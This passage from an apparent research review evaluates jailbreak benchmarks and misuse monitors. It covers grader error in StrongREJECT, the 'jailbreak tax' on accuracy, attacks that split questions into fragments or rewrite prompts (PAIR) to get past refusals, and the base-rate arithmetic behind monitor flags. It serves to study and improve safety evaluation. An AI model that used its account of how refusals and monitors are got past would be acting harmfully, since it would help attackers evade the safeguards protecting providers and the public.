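Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. On average, StrongREJECT's scores were only 0.012 above the human ratings, and HarmBench's grader did almost as well, at 0.013. But on answers that people considered at least partly harmful, StrongREJECT's average error was about 0.2. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reprints a version of the grading prompt that includes an instruction to choose the higher rating when unsure.

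A bigger limitation is that a convincing answer can be wrong. Nikolić and colleagues avoided this problem by using questions with known answers. They define the jailbreak tax as the share of a model's accuracy that an attacker loses by using a jailbreak:

tax = (B − J) / B

The jailbreak tax is the proportional drop from B, the model's accuracy before it was trained to refuse, to J, its accuracy on the questions the jailbreak gets it to answer. Across the eight jailbreaks tested, the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 94% of the grade-school maths problems, so with a tax of 91% it would get about 8% of its answers right.

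A jailbreak's success rate did not predict its tax. For example, if a model's normal accuracy is 94%, a jailbreak that always gets an answer but has a 90% tax would get correct answers to 9% of the questions. A jailbreak that works only 20% of the time but has no tax would get correct answers to 19%. A test that counted refusals would rate the first jailbreak five times as effective, although the second gets twice as many correct answers.

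The two studies disagree about PAIR, the method that repeatedly rewrites a prompt. Souly and colleagues call it effective, while Nikolić and colleagues found that it caused one of the largest drops in accuracy on maths. Both may be right, since StrongREJECT's questions are easy and its grader gives high scores to convincing answers, whereas the answer to a maths problem has to be exactly right. PAIR may also change the question, although Nikolić's team told the rewriting model not to.

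The tax is an unreliable safeguard because attackers can choose a jailbreak with a low tax, like those the AI Security Institute's experts found. Further training also removed the models' refusals with little loss of accuracy. The tax was smaller when Nikolić and colleagues used Claude's real refusals instead of an artificial ban. PAIR and a related method got past these refusals more than 99% of the time, and accuracy fell by at most 26%. Some of that drop may come from the choice of problems, because the team kept only those that Claude had already solved in a harmless version.

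Splitting a question can also lower accuracy, as it did on WMDP. BSD therefore counts correct answers, but it gives an attacker full credit for a correct final answer even if the model refused many of the pieces along the way. GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the pieces that the attacker sent it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42.0%. An attacker who sends twelve pieces to GPT-5 would get about six refusals on dangerous biology, which could easily draw attention to his account.

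Running the combined pieces gives better evidence that they fit together. But the simulated targets in FragBench's sandbox have no one defending them against attack, and the language model that checks the result can be wrong.

Nobody can ethically test for real-world harm. The closest substitute is a human uplift study, which measures how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks or with related tasks that also have peaceful uses. Incident reports describe actual harm, but a provider knows only what happened on its own service and may be unable to tell what its model contributed.

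### Partial success and grader error

An average score across steps can hide whether an attacker completed any task. Suppose a task has ten steps that must all succeed, and an attacker has an independent 90% chance of completing each one. The attacker's average score is 90%, but they complete the whole task only about 35% of the time.

All-or-nothing scoring has the opposite fault, because nine correct steps may be very useful to someone who can do the tenth himself. Kothamasu and colleagues sensibly report both complete tasks and individual checkpoints. It would also help to report which parts were missing and whether the weak model could have supplied them, because a pupil who lacks only a title for her essay is much closer to success than one who lacks the argument.

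Grader error matters most when real successes are rare. If s is the true success rate, e is the share of failures that the grader accepts, and m is the share of successes it rejects, the reported rate is

reported = s(1 − m) + (1 − s)e

Suppose e and m are both 9%. If the true rate is 50%, the errors cancel out and the reported rate is also 50%. If the true rate is 2%, the reported rate is 10.6%. A new safeguard that cut the true rate tenfold, from 2% to 0.2%, would lower the reported rate only from 10.6% to 9.2%.

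Researchers can correct for this if they know both kinds of error:

s = (reported − e) / (1 − e − m)

To find e and m, people have to check samples of both the answers the grader accepted and those it rejected. A single agreement rate, such as the 91% for DecompBench's judge, doesn't show whether the errors raised or lowered the success rate.

### How many flags would be correct?

Rare events cause the same problem for monitors. In the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, the monitor that judges the agent's latest action flagged 94.3% of harmful conversations at a false-positive rate of up to 10%. They note that misuse is common in such benchmarks but rare in reality.

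Suppose one user in 10,000 is misusing a service, each user has one conversation, and the monitor performs as well as it did in the benchmark. If π is the share of users who are misusers, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

With f at 10%, the result is about 0.00094, or one correct flag in 1,060. The table shows the results for a million users if the provider could lower the false-positive rate without losing recall.

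| False-positive rate | Misusers flagged | Honest users flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94 | 99,990 | 0.09% |
| 1% | 94 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 94 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 94 | 100 | 49% |

For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be πr/(1 − π), or 0.0094%, about a thousandth of the benchmark's limit. In practice, a stricter threshold would also miss more attackers.

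The target is even harder to reach if people use the service often. A user with 50 harmless conversations, each with a 0.01% chance of being flagged, has about a 0.5% chance of at least one flag. At that rate, only about one flagged user in 50 would be a misuser.

How much this matters depends on what a flag triggers. A provider could tolerate a thousand false flags for every correct one if each flag only started another automatic check. If the second check wrongly flagged 0.1% of the honest users it received, the combined false-positive rate would be 0.01%, provided the two checks made unrelated mistakes. Their mistakes would probably be related, because the honest users whom the first monitor flags are the ones who most resemble attackers. For account bans, even the last row of the table would be troubling, with about one honest user banned for every misuser.

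### Measuring a false-positive rate of 0.01%

If a monitor flags none of n independent benign users, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is probably below 0.01% would therefore take 30,000 benign users with no flags. Estimating a rate of 0.01% to within about 20% would take a million users, of whom about 100 would be flagged.

DecomposedHarm has 583 benign sequences. A monitor that flagged none of them could still have an actual false-positive rate of 0.5%. At that rate, if one user in 10,000 were a misuser, only about one flag in 55 would be correct.

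The sample also needs the right mix of users. Suppose 1% of users do legitimate work in security or biology, and the monitor flags 1% of them. The overall false-flag rate would then be 0.01% even if the monitor never flagged anyone else. A tester could measure the rate in this group fairly precisely with 10,000 of these users, but would still need a much larger sample of ordinary users to confirm that false flags among them are extremely rare.

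Researchers could generate a million synthetic conversations, but they would be useful only if they resembled real ones in every way that affects the monitor. For FragBench, for example, Mehta and colleagues tried to match the lengths of the benign and malicious chains, but a bug produced too many benign chains with eight steps. The benign chains have 7 to 14 steps and the malicious ones 4 to 16, so a chain with five steps is apparently always an attack. Real users also abandon projects, return to them months later and share accounts with relatives, and a generator may not imitate this behavior unless someone thinks to ask for it.

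Real traffic avoids these problems but raises privacy concerns. To test a monitor that works across sessions, researchers need each person's linked history, which may reveal much more than a single conversation, even with names removed. Providers have this data, but outside researchers generally don't. Brown and colleagues mention Clio, an Anthropic system that groups millions of conversation snippets to find coordinated abuse, but note that no one has published a quantitative evaluation of its detection.

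A provider could run the monitor on its own traffic and publish only the totals. It wouldn't need to know in advance which users are honest. Since almost all of them are, the share of users flagged is effectively an upper limit on the false-positive rate. To estimate how many flags were correct in the last row of the table, staff would have to review about 194 flagged histories out of a million. Anthropic already publishes a similar figure for its newer filters, but per query rather than per user.

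This method can't measure recall, because nobody knows how many attackers the monitor missed. To measure it, the provider would need to add test attacks to the traffic, as Anthropic does when it checks whether its monitors flag its bounty hunters.

### What to publish

Release policies differ across the five evaluations and are not always consistent. Mehta and colleagues restrict access to some sensitive prompts and to the fragments they revised to get past the judge, but they publish the revision code. Someone with enough skill could use it with new prompts to produce similar fragments. Kothamasu and colleagues link to their dataset in the abstract but promise in an appendix to allow only gated access. Their CC BY 4.0 licence also lets anyone who has the data share it.

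Pramod and colleagues plan to release everything because, they argue, their harmful tasks come from public datasets and the conversations add no detail beyond what those datasets contain. That argument seems reasonable for simulated emails and invented companies, but it would be a bad one for BSD, whose questions are meant to be harder and more harmful than the public ones they came from.

Restricting access to a test makes it harder for developers to train on it, but also harder for outsiders to check it. Outsiders can do some of that checking without seeing the hazardous text. Pramod and colleagues intend to publish the score each monitor gave each message, so others can try different thresholds without rerunning the models. The maintainers of a restricted benchmark could likewise publish every model's result on every question, with the questions identified only by number. Outsiders could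 then calculate error bars, look for questions that all weak models now answer correctly, and compare attacks question by question. The maintainers could also run other people's models and monitors on the hidden tasks, and give a few subject experts access to verify the answers.
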